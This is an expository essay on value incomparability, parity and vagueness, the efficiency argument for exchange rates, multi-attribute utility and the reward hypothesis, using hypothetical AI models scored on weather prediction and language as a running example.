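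Domination doesn't require a formula either. *Dimensions of Value*, by Hedden and Muñoz, defends *Strong Pareto*, the principle that if one thing dominates another across the dimensions of value, it is better overall. Ruth Chang had questioned this because adding pleasure to a life may leave it unbalanced and no better overall. One possible answer is that balance is itself a dimension, so the extra pleasure made the life worse in one respect.

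### A great composer and a bad painter

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denies that any two things of value are incomparable, even when choosing between them involves a trade-off. One of her best-known arguments compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Composing and painting are different in kind, and no unit measures both, but Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi.

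This is a *notable–nominal* comparison, between an outstanding example of one kind of achievement and a trivial example of another. We can say that Mozart was more creative, so a difference in kind isn't enough to make two things incomparable. Models P and T from the first section are a similar case, since T gives up one point of weather prediction for 49 points of language.

The covering value here is creativity, just as it was usefulness for getting to Queens when comparing the two maps. Chang argues that asking which of two things is better makes no sense without a covering value. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, the psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) note that even chalk and cheese can be compared as paperweights.

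Things sometimes seem incomparable only because the covering value is unclear. Dorr and colleagues give the example of asking whether a seminar is longer than Fifth Avenue, which has no sensible answer because a seminar is long in time and a street is long in space. Similarly, the weather service and the translation company from the first section mean different things by "Is P better than R?", so their different answers don't contradict each other.

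The question is harder for a hospital that needs both flood warnings and translations. Its covering value would be something like "good for this hospital", which has to combine accuracy in both domains. Chang argues that people can use such values even when there is no ordinary word for them. But having a covering value doesn't guarantee that one option is better. For example, Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, but it is much less clear whether he is more creative than Michelangelo.

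### Friendship and money

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some goods, by their nature, cannot be exchanged for money. Someone who would sell a friendship for the right price misunderstands friendship, because refusing to put a price on it is part of being a friend. In one of his examples, a person might accept a job that meant a month away from their spouse, but be insulted by an offer of money simply to stay away for a month, because that offer treats the spouse's company as something for sale.

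The example shows that people object to certain transactions, but not that they can't compare the goods. The person who takes the job has decided that the work is worth a month apart. Someone who thought friendship was worth far more than money would also refuse to sell a friendship.

Even if Raz is right about friendship, his argument doesn't extend easily to world models. A developer who accepts slightly worse forecasts in exchange for much better translations hasn't misunderstood what forecasting is. The argument might apply if the forecasts protected something that people refuse to put a monetary value on, such as the lives of people in a flood-prone town.

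### Sartre's student

The best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked starts with a close choice and makes one option slightly better. Ronald de Sousa published it in 1974 as an objection to completeness, the assumption in decision theory that a person can rank any two options. Raz later applied it to value.

A case described by Jean-Paul Sartre works well as an illustration. During the German occupation of France, one of his students had to choose between going to England to join the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who lived for him alone. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. Suppose that neither choice is better than the other. Suppose also that the Free French start to issue slightly warmer uniforms. The argument then has three premises:

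1. Joining is not better than staying, and staying is not better than joining.
2. Joining with a warmer uniform is better than joining without one.
3. Joining with a warmer uniform is not better than staying.

If joining and staying were equally good, anything better than joining would also be better than staying. Joining with a warmer uniform would then be better than staying, which contradicts the third premise. So joining and staying are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are unranked.

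A small improvement to one option is enough to break a real tie. If someone is choosing between two identical €10 notes, adding a coin to one of them makes the choice easy. Raz's example compares a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer, and in Chang's version the clarinettist gets a pay rise of ten dollars. Few people would think that the rise made the clarinettist's career better than the lawyer's.

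The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The doubtful premises are the first and third, which state that one option is *not* better. The student may only be entitled to say that he can't tell, or that there is no clear answer. Philosophers have proposed four main explanations of such cases, two of which reject the argument for this kind of reason.

### Why neither option seems better

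Raz's explanation is *incomparability*. It is false that joining is better, that staying is better, or that they are equally good, and no other relation ranks them.

Chang objects to this with a chain of cases. The first case is a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative. Each sculptor after that is slightly better than the last, until the chain reaches Michelangelo. Chang holds that when two very different things are comparable, a small change in one respect can't make them incomparable. Mozart and the bad sculptor are comparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be too.

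This resembles the fallacious argument that nobody can go bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Somewhere in the series, the sculptors stop being clearly less creative than Mozart, so small improvements do eventually change how a sculptor compares with him. A defender of Raz can say that comparability also changes somewhere in the series.

Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Parity would be a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Parfit and Griffin had proposed a similar relation, rough equality. In Parfit's example, a poet and a novelist compete for a prize and neither is worse than the other. A second poet could be slightly better than the first without being better than the novelist.

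The main difficulty for parity is distinguishing it from incomparability. On both accounts neither option is better, they are not equal, and a small improvement doesn't settle the choice. Joshua Gert argued that parity can be defined using the three ordinary relations, so it may not be a new one. Parity also isn't transitive. Joining with a warmer uniform may be on a par with staying, and staying on a par with joining, but joining with the warmer uniform is better than joining without it. Chang can reply that calling options "on a par" still describes how they compare, whereas calling them "incomparable" denies that they compare at all.

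John Broome's explanation is *vagueness*. He imagines a series of legal careers, ranging from much worse than a given musical career to much better. In the middle, neither the legal career nor the musical one seems better. Raz would say it is false that either is better there, whereas Broome says it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

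Broome also tried to show that Raz's view is impossible. He relied on the *collapsing principle*, which says that if A is not better than B, and it is not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. Suppose Raz is right about the middle of the zone. Near the top of the zone, there should be a legal career that is clearly no worse than the musical career, but it should be unclear whether it is better. The principle implies that this legal career is better, so the case is not unclear. Raz's view would therefore require the zone to have a perfectly sharp edge, which is hard to believe of a word like "better".

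Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues have a counterexample. Suppose, with weights added for illustration, that a sculptor is soldering a 2-kilogram crown onto a 100-kilogram bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is not lighter than 100 kilograms, and it is not false that the statue is heavier than that, so by the principle it is heavier. By the same reasoning, it is lighter than 102 kilograms. But the crown as a whole either is or isn't part of the statue, so the statue must weigh either 100 or 102 kilograms.

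Without the principle, vagueness is still a possible explanation, but Broome hasn't ruled out Raz's. Chang objects to the vagueness explanation on other grounds. If a man is borderline bald, people can decide to call him bald and nothing important is left to argue about. But when two critics disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, deciding how to use the word "creative" doesn't end the disagreement. Vagueness can matter more than Chang's comparison suggests, though, and Broome accepts that the vague zone may be wide and important.

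Dorr and colleagues answer Chang with a long series of careers that alternates between music and law and improves very gradually from bad to good. People are reluctant to say of any two neighbouring careers that the later one is good and the earlier one isn't. But if no neighbours differed in this way, the last career could be good only if the first one was too. This is a standard sign of vagueness. Dorr and colleagues think that these judgements about neighbouring careers feel no different from the judgement that neither of two careers is better, so the feeling can't show that vagueness is absent.

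Donald Regan's explanation is ignorance. He holds that if two things are described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Judgements about careers involve many considerations, so people may fail to see which career is better. A student who didn't know which choice was better would not find out by learning about the uniforms.

The student's choice was hard partly because he didn't know what would happen. As Sartre noted, he might have got stuck in Spain on the way to England or ended up filling in forms in an office. But even if he had known exactly how both lives would go, the choice would probably still have been hard, and it is not obvious what fact he would have been missing. The same problem arises for someone who knows every score of P and R and everything the models will be used for. Regan has to say that there is still an exact truth about which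 model is better, even though no further test would reveal it.

### The case for a complete ranking

Dorr and colleagues defend a principle they call *Comparability*. Roughly, if it makes sense to ask how good two things are, then one is at least as good as the other. They apply the same principle to every word with a comparative form, including "funny" and "healthy".

Dorr and colleagues draw part of their evidence from ordinary reasoning. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sounds like a valid inference, but if the two papers were unranked, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. They argue that the rarity of unranked papers doesn't explain why the inference sounds valid, since many other generalisations have rare exceptions and inferences based on them don't sound valid. For example, "this is food, so it isn't a pecan pie" sounds like a bad inference,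 even though most food isn't pecan pie.

Their stronger argument uses a principle called *Strong Monotonicity*: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose that a clarinettist's career is only just good, that it would not be good with ten dollars less pay, and that a lawyer's career is unranked against both versions. If the lawyer's career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinettist's. If it isn't good, it is worse than the better-paid clarinettist's. Either way, the lawyer's career is ranked against one of the two versions, which contradicts the assumption.

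Someone who believes that some careers are unranked could say that this never happens at the boundary between good and not good. But people usually call careers unranked because each is better in some ways and worse in others, and that is as true at the boundary as anywhere else. They would also need exceptions at the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good", and at many more.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Johan Gustafsson did so for "good", because the principle conflicts with incomparability when combined with some other assumptions about value. Risberg and Carlsson (*In defense of value incomparability*, 2024) also reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintain that incomparability is possible. The principle is easy to believe when one career is clearly good and the other clearly isn't. It is less obvious that a clarinettist's career that counts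 as good by a margin of only ten dollars must be better than every legal career that narrowly fails to count as good. Dorr and colleagues answer that the principle still sounds right when stated generally, as in "any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy".

Chrisoula Andreou suggests another possibility in a talk on a variant of the argument that uses huge improvements instead of small ones. She thinks that if any options are incomparable, at least one of them resists classification as positive, negative or fairly neutral. This may make Strong Monotonicity harder to apply, since the argument assumes that the lawyer's career is either good or not good.

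Dorr and colleagues attribute the case of Sartre's student to vagueness. People who say that joining isn't better than staying may mean only that it isn't *definitely* better, which is compatible with a complete ranking. They add that people often use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee might call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that, if they were, one more term of teaching would have made one of them better. The small-improvement argument may depend on switching from a loose standard to a strict one.

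Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl accept a surprising consequence of their view, which is that a single cent can make the difference between a career that is good and one that isn't. In a companion paper, they derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that its critics may take these as more reasons to reject it.

Even if they are right, Comparability would not give developers a value exchange rate. It implies that P is better than R, worse than R, or equally good for the hospital, but it may be vague which of these is true. It also applies only within one meaning of "good", so it doesn't imply that the weather service and the translation company should rank the models the same way.

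### Whether people choose with a common currency

Economists and psychologists often model choice as if people gave every option a score on one scale, such as utility or happiness. Walasek and Brown argue that no such scale exists. They think people choose using "covering values" that depend on the situation, and that there is no common measure for comparing these values with one another.

In Walasek and Brown's main example, a university is choosing between two job candidates. One has a teaching score of 4 out of 10 and an h-index of 62, which measures how often other researchers cite the candidate's work. The other has a teaching score of 7 and an h-index of 40. Walasek and Brown say that 22 points of h-index neither outweigh nor fail to outweigh 3 points of teaching. The university can trade off two qualities only if both contribute to the same covering value. For instance, being outgoing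 and being conscientious both contribute to teaching, so a candidate who is much more outgoing but slightly less conscientious may be the better teacher overall.

Much of Walasek and Brown's evidence is that people value things inconsistently. In one study, the amount people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. Walasek and Brown argue that this is surprising if people can convert money and pain into one currency. But we should expect some effect of this kind even with a common currency, because a pound matters less to someone who has more money.

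They also cite experiments in which people chose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants had the option of answering that they "cannot compare" the flats, and they chose it almost 20 per cent of the time. They tended to do so where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So people seem to distinguish a tie from a failure to compare, as the small-improvement argument requires, though most of the time they didn't report such a failure.

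If people have no common currency, they may rely on ranks, counting how many respects each option wins on. This can produce inconsistent choices, as with three flats ranked from 1 (best) to 3:

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Flat 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flat 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Flat 1 beats Flat 2 on location and size. Flat 2 beats Flat 3 on location and rent. But Flat 3 beats Flat 1 on rent and size, so the preferences are circular. Walasek and Brown think this helps explain why people in experiments often reverse their preferences. Reversals could also happen if people had a common scale but used it carelessly, so they don't show that no such scale exists.

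Some evidence on the other side comes from brain scans, which show that activity in some regions towards the front of the brain follows the value of many different rewards, including money, smells and attractive faces. In one study, this activity followed the rate at which people exchanged money for the chance to see attractive faces. Walasek and Brown reply that simpler rules can produce the same pattern, such as choosing by whichever attribute varies most between the options. But Camillo Padoa-Schioppa objected that this rule fails when the goods differ in kind, because using it requires comparing how much their different attributes vary.

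Jonathan Baron objects that some choices between very different goods are easy. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection. She would accept treatment without hesitation, even if it raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown answer that people could make such choices by a simple rule, without weighing one good against the other.

A simple rule that also works in similar cases is hard to find. Always putting the pregnancy first would mean refusing the treatment, while always putting the woman's own health first would mean accepting a large risk of miscarriage to cure a mild headache. To avoid both mistakes, the rule has to consider how much is at stake on each side. The same is true of the university. If one candidate had an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 2, and the other had 61 and 9, few committees that cared about both research and teaching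 would find the choice difficult.

These easy cases show that people can sometimes weigh different goods against each other, but not that they have one scale for everything, since a rough sense of what is large and small would be enough to decide them. Walasek and Brown may be right that people lack a universal currency, even if they go too far in denying that research and teaching can be weighed together. How people choose doesn't settle which option is better, because they might use poor rules where a correct ranking exists, or invent a consistent ranking where there is none.

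### From step 4 to step 5

If pluralism is true, it supports step 4 in the relevant sense, that some goods have no common measure of value. This leaves open whether weather prediction and language are such goods. The owner of the lever-pulling robot wanted accurate pictures and accurate rewards for the same purpose, so the number of successful lifts measured the value of both. A hospital that wants forecasts to prevent deaths and translations to comfort patients is more plausibly dealing with two basic values.

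Step 5 doesn't follow even then. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, and the hospital that gives strict priority to saving lives can rank all its policies. Step 5 doesn't need step 4 either, because Parfit's two ordeals may be unranked even though both are bad only for the pain. A defender of step 5 has to look at particular pairs of models and ask whether a small improvement to one of them would settle the choice.

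P and R are a plausible case. Suppose the hospital sees neither as better, and a new version of P scores 91 on weather instead of 90. If the hospital still sees neither as better, it has some reason to think that P and R were never equally good. On Raz's or Chang's view, neither model is then better for the hospital. If "better" is vague, there is no clear fact about whether either is better. If Regan is right, one of the models may be better without anyone knowing it, or the two may be exactly equal and the hospital wrong to think that the new version of P is no better than R.

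## Whether avoiding waste commits a chooser to an exchange rate

A hospital that can't rank P and R may still face many smaller choices between weather and language, such as which data to buy or how to use computing time. Decision theory's strongest reply to step 5 is that if these choices don't all follow one exchange rate, the hospital can do worse on both than it could have for the same money.

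### Two projects and a unit of compute for each

Suppose a developer has two projects and one unit of compute to spend on each. In project 1, the unit adds either 2 points to a model's weather score or 1 point to its language score. In project 2, it adds either 1 point to weather or 2 to language. There are four ways to spend the compute:

| Project 1 | Project 2 | Weather gained | Language gained |
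|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Weather | 3 | 0 |
| Weather | Language | 2 | 2 |
| Language | Weather | 1 | 1 |
| Language | Language | 0 | 3 |

Gaining (1, 1) is a waste, because the same compute could have gained (2, 2). The waste is easy to miss if separate teams run the projects, since each team can defend its choice as a reasonable balance between the two objectives.

As before, let $v$ be the number of weather points that one language point is worth. Choosing language in project 1 makes sense only if $v$ is at least 2, and choosing weather in project 2 makes sense only if $v$ is at most one half, so no single $v$ fits both choices. A developer who sticks to any fixed rate will avoid the waste, gaining (3, 0) if $v$ is below one half, (2, 2) if it is between one half and 2, and (0, 3) if it is above 2.

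Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with and no more oranges. No fixed rate between apples and oranges would justify all three trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded oranges away for fewer.

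His main example is a hospital administrator named Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would save one life for $1 million, while $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save about 100 lives. If Robert spends the money as well as he can, his choices will look as if he had put a price on a life. For example, he might fund everything below $500,000 per life saved and reject everything above it.

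This price reflects only how many lives Robert's last dollars could have saved elsewhere. He doesn't care about money at all, so the price is not a judgement about what a life is worth. With a bigger budget he could fund more expensive treatments and the price would rise, so it is a technical exchange rate. A value exchange rate enters only if Robert stops treating all lives alike. Yudkowsky imagines that he values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. If Robert doesn't apply that ratio consistently, he could have saved more people of one age without losing anyone of the other. But the argument doesn't show that five is the right number.

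The argument works best when each option is small compared with the budget. Robert can't fund a $200 million programme, however many lives it would save per dollar. His choices may also fit a range of prices. If he funds everything below $500,000 per life and nothing above $600,000, and no option falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

### Sixty thousand lives a year

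Tammy Tengs and John Graham looked for this kind of waste in American spending on health and safety. With several colleagues, they first collected cost estimates for 587 measures, including medical treatments and limits on toxic emissions. According to *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), the median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

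Tengs and Graham had national figures for 185 of the measures, so they could compare actual spending with the best use of the same money. Tengs reported the results for NCPA, an American think tank. The 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life. The difference was about 60,000 lives a year.

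For instance, screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to the screening programme would have paid to screen the 20 per cent of black newborns it missed. Tengs estimated that this would add 192 years of life annually, with a negligible effect on the plant workers' life expectancy.

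Tengs also drew a frontier showing the most years of life that each level of spending could save. She thought it was clear that a chooser should be on this frontier, but not where on it. Spending the full $21.4 billion efficiently would mean paying up to about $600,000 for a year of life. Someone willing to pay at most $100,000 should choose a point with lower spending.

The estimate of 60,000 lives is open to serious doubt. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, argues that some of the waste never existed. The 185 measures included 90 environmental ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into effect. Tengs said that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 measures that the agency had not put into effect as at least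 partly in operation. Tengs replied that experts she had consulted said such measures might be in use to some extent anyway. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. If they did not, there was no spending on those measures to move to a better use.

She also objects to how the study measured benefits. It left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. It counted years of life instead of lives, which gives less weight to saving older people. It discounted future benefits by 5 per cent a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year today.

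These objections show that the efficiency argument is limited, because whether one choice dominates another depends on which objectives are listed, as it did for the models in the first section. Someone who pays more for a year of life in one programme than in another may also be paying for something else.

Some comparisons will hold under almost any change to the list. The emission controls, for example, cost about 23,000 times as much per year of life saved as the screening did. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981), an earlier comparison of 57 programmes, found that varying the value placed on preventing a death, even over a broad range, usually did not change the policy conclusion.

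### Finding the weights that fit a choice

An efficient choice often fits some exchange rate, and the reason is geometric. In the first section, Q was best for a middle range of $v$. If the hospital gives weather a weight of $w$ and language a weight of $1-w$, so that $v = (1-w)/w$, Q has the highest weighted total when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. P has the highest total when $w$ is above 0.6, and R does when $w$ is below 0.4.

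On a graph with weather on one axis and language on the other, points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. To find the best model, we slide this line outwards until it reaches the last available point. For any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, that point is Q. A line that touches Q with no available model beyond it is called a *supporting line*. With more than two objectives, it becomes a *supporting hyperplane*.

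Such a line always exists when the set of attainable scores is *convex*, meaning that every point on the straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. In that case, for any option $x^*$ on the Pareto frontier, there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and not all zero, such that

$$\sum_i w_i f_i(x^*) \ge \sum_i w_i f_i(x) \quad \text{for every available } x$$

The converse holds whether or not the set is convex. If all the weights are positive, the option with the highest total can't be dominated, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total.

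A budget that covers many small projects gives a nearly convex set, since the developer can approximate any mixture of two plans by funding some projects from each. This is why a single price describes Robert's spending so well. A hospital that must choose one model from a short list can't mix its options this way.

### A balanced model that no weights select

Suppose the hospital can choose only among P, R and a new model, U, which scores 55 on both tests. Neither P nor R dominates U, because each scores lower than U on one test. U's weighted total is always 55. The scores of P and R add up to 130 on each test, so their weighted totals also add up to 130. At least one of those totals is therefore always 65 or more, so no weighted sum can select U.

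Choosing U may still be sensible. If a score below 50 makes forecasts or translations too unreliable to use, U is the only model that can do both jobs. The hospital could rank models by the lower of their two scores, which gives U 55 and the others 40. This rule is consistent and never picks a dominated model over the one that dominates it, but it has no fixed exchange rate, because an extra point on weather counts for nothing when a model already scores higher on weather than on language.

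*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes the same limit for networks trained on a weighted sum of losses. Trying different weights finds only the convex part of the frontier. Hu and colleagues proved that when a network has too little capacity, a weighted sum can miss some options on the frontier, including balanced ones.

A version of the earlier rainfall example shows how this happens. Suppose a network has to reproduce the rainfall in Oslo, Nairobi and Lima, but its shared layer can pass on only one number. Each city's figure has a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of −0.2. If the network passes on Oslo's figure minus Nairobi's, it can account for 60 per cent of the variation in each of those cities and none in Lima. If it passes on twice Oslo's figure plus twice Nairobi's minus Lima's, it can account for 36 per cent in all three.

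The balanced version is on the Pareto frontier, but no weights select it. There are three lopsided versions, one for each pair of cities, and for any weights, at least one of them has a weighted average of 40 per cent or more.

Hu and colleagues suggest randomisation as a remedy. A system that picked one of the three lopsided networks at random each day would average 40 per cent for every city, which beats 36. Similarly, tossing a coin between P and R gives an expected score of 65 on both tests. Randomising suits a user who cares about long-run averages, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs usable forecasts and translations on the same day.

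It is unclear how often the problem matters in practice. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) tested weighted sums on networks and datasets of many sizes and did not find the problem to be an issue, though it says there may be exceptions. But in experiments on a real dataset, Hu and colleagues found that specialised training methods could reach balanced solutions that weighted sums could not.

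### The utility theorem

Ranking models by their lower score still places them on a single numerical scale. The best-known argument that rational choosers must have such a scale is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, in which each outcome has some probability. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theorem's four axioms. Here $A \succsim B$ means the chooser likes $A$ at least as much as $B$.

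- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- *Independence*: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change which one is preferable.
- *Continuity*: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good to the chooser as $B$.

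The theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

The chooser therefore maximises expected utility. The zero point and unit of $u$ are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. If a hospital prefers Q to P and P to R, we can set $u(Q) = 1$ and $u(R) = 0$. If the hospital is indifferent between P for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of Q and a 20 per cent chance of R, $u(P)$ must be 0.8.

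People often violate these axioms. Yudkowsky describes a version of a famous experiment in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with the chances of winning halved, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the $1 million option in the first to prefer it in the second.

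Completeness is the most important axiom for step 5. It requires a chooser either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. By the small-improvement argument, a hospital that prefers neither P nor R, even after P improves by one point, isn't indifferent between them, so it violates completeness. Using the theorem to argue that the hospital must have an exchange rate therefore assumes that it can compare every pair of options. Bowling and colleagues note that in 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without this axiom.

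Avoiding waste in a single choice doesn't commit a chooser to an exchange rate. A hospital with no preference between (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3) can still reject (1, 1) as wasteful and pick any of the other three. An observer could then find a value of $v$ that fits the choice, even though the hospital never had one in mind. Avoiding waste is harder when choices arrive one at a time, and philosophers disagree about whether incomplete preferences then lead to waste. The Effective Altruism Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem shows they do.

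### Asking the hospital for its weights

If the hospital does have complete preferences, an analyst can find its exchange rates by interview. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard method, *multi-attribute utility theory*, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

The analyst first checks that the hospital's attitude to risks in weather scores doesn't depend on the language score, and vice versa. Next, the analyst makes a separate utility scale for each score. If the models' scores range from 40 to 90, the weather utility $u_W$ is 0 at 40 and 1 at 90. If the hospital is indifferent between a guaranteed score of 55 and a coin toss between 40 and 90, then $u_W$ is 0.5 at 55. Suppose the hospital's answers to further questions show that $u_W$ is 0.8 at 70, and that its answers for language are the same.

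The analyst then has to connect the two scales. The hospital compares P, which scores (90, 40), with a lottery that gives (90, 90) with probability $p$ and (40, 40) otherwise. The analyst varies $p$ until the hospital is indifferent, and that value of $p$ is the weather weight, $k_W$. The same question about R gives the language weight, $k_L$. The utility of any model is then

$$u = k_W u_W + k_L u_L + (1 - k_W - k_L)\,u_W u_L$$

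Suppose both weights are 0.3. P and R each have a utility of 0.3, U has 0.4 and Q has about 0.74. The last term rewards balance, so this hospital prefers U to both P and R. No weighted sum of the raw scores could produce that preference. If the two weights added to 1, the last term would disappear.

The weights depend on the range of scores. Here $k_W$ measures how much the hospital cares about raising the weather score from 40 to 90. If the worst model on offer scored 80 on weather, there would be less to gain and the weight should be lower. The question of whether weather is more important than language therefore has no clear answer until someone specifies the range of scores for each.

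A hospital might be unable to name an exact $p$. If it could say only that both weights were between 0.2 and 0.5, the formula would still put Q above P for all those weights, but it would not settle whether U was better than P. If the analyst pressed for an exact figure, the hospital's answer might not describe a preference it already had.

Another approach is to infer the weights from past choices, but any behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that we can always construct one that rates whatever the agent did above everything else. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, argues that explaining choices by a utility function derived from those same choices is circular, unless the function can also predict choices in other situations.

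Edmonds gives the example of chess players, who judge a position by the number of pieces they have, the central squares they control and the time left on the clock. The trade-offs between these vary from one position to the next, so he thinks they are a result of the player's decision and not its motive. But all three matter because they help the player win, and a good enough player could in principle compare them by their effect on the chance of winning, so the example is better evidence against a fixed exchange rate than against a common measure.

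### Whether one reward is enough

Computer scientists have had a similar dispute about *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trying to increase a numerical reward. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single number. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough*, suggesting that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence and all its abilities. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might learn about tides, make tools and persuade people to help.

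Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents should keep a separate reward for each objective, partly because a weighted sum misses balanced options such as U. This is a good objection to weighted sums, but not to single numbers in general, since the hospital's utility function selected U.

They also point out that a single number can't represent some strict priorities, such as that of the hospital that considers patients' comfort only when two policies save the same number of lives. If comfort scores ran from 0 to 99, adding 100 points for each life saved would rank all certain outcomes correctly. But the hospital would then accept an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a life for one more point of comfort, since that risk lowers the expected score by only 0.1 points. Strict priority rules out this trade, so it violates continuity.

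Bowling and colleagues examined Sutton's original hypothesis and neither confirmed nor refuted it. They proved that it holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step if and only if preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth one. Under the fifth axiom, the value of a step $t$ followed by a sequence of experiences $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is how much the rest still counts. Without this axiom, a single reward can still represent the preferences, but it may have to depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, an agent that wants to raise the lower of two running totals can't tell how much a point of weather is worth unless it knows both totals.

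Limits on averages can also violate independence. A hospital might want the best possible weather forecasts as long as the expected language score is at least 50. It would prefer Q to P, because P scores only 40 on language. If each is mixed half and half with R, the mixture of Q and R has expected scores of 55 for weather and 80 for language, while the mixture of P and R has 65 for both. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the hospital would now prefer the one with P.

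Vamplew and colleagues could take this as proof that some reasonable goals don't fit a single reward. Someone who accepts the axioms could answer that the goal is badly stated. If patients are at risk whenever the language score is below 50, R's score of 90 doesn't make a half chance of ending up with P any safer. The hospital should then apply the limit to every outcome, which removes the reversal. But the original limit makes sense if the hospital switches between models every day and cares only about the monthly average. The outcome is then the monthly average, so the hospital should compare whole months instead of treating each day's model as a separate gamble.

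Separate rewards have practical advantages even if a suitable single number exists. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its users' priorities change, and can show people which trade-offs are available. They note that the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for how it is used. If the engineers combine safety and travel time into one reward before training, the people responsible for the car's use may never see the choice the engineers made for them.

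### Which rate to use

The efficiency argument shows that the lack of a correct exchange rate doesn't justify a developer using a different one in every project. It doesn't show that any rate is correct, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that the theorem doesn't determine what anyone should value or how much.

In the first section, $v$ was 0.3 for the weather service and 4 for the translation company. If each ran both projects alone, the service would gain (3, 0) and the company (0, 3), and neither would waste anything. Suppose they become partners, with the company running project 1 and the service running project 2. If each keeps its own rate, the company chooses language, the service chooses weather, and together they gain (1, 1).

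Both partners would prefer (2, 2). They can get it by agreeing on any rate between one half and 2, even though neither thinks such a rate reflects what forecasts and translations are worth.

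## How to choose when neither option is better and they are not equal

The two partners could settle on a rate between one half and 2 because each already had a rate. A hospital that considers neither P nor R better, and does not consider them equal, has no such rate, but it still has to run one of the models. Its preferences violate completeness, the axiom that a chooser must rank every pair of options, with ties allowed. Much of decision theory works without that axiom, though sequences of choices and choices under uncertainty become harder.

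### A range of exchange rates

In 1962 Robert Aumann removed completeness from the utility theorem. He showed that a chooser whose preferences have gaps can still have a utility function $u$ for which

$$A \succ B \implies u(A) > u(B)$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the chooser prefers $A$. In the original theorem the implication also runs the other way, so anyone who knows $u$ can read off the preferences. In Aumann's version, $A$ may have the higher number even though the chooser has no preference between the two. Maximising $u$ never leads people to act against a preference they have. But it fills the gaps with rankings that aren't theirs, and another function that fits their preferences equally well may fill the gaps the opposite way.

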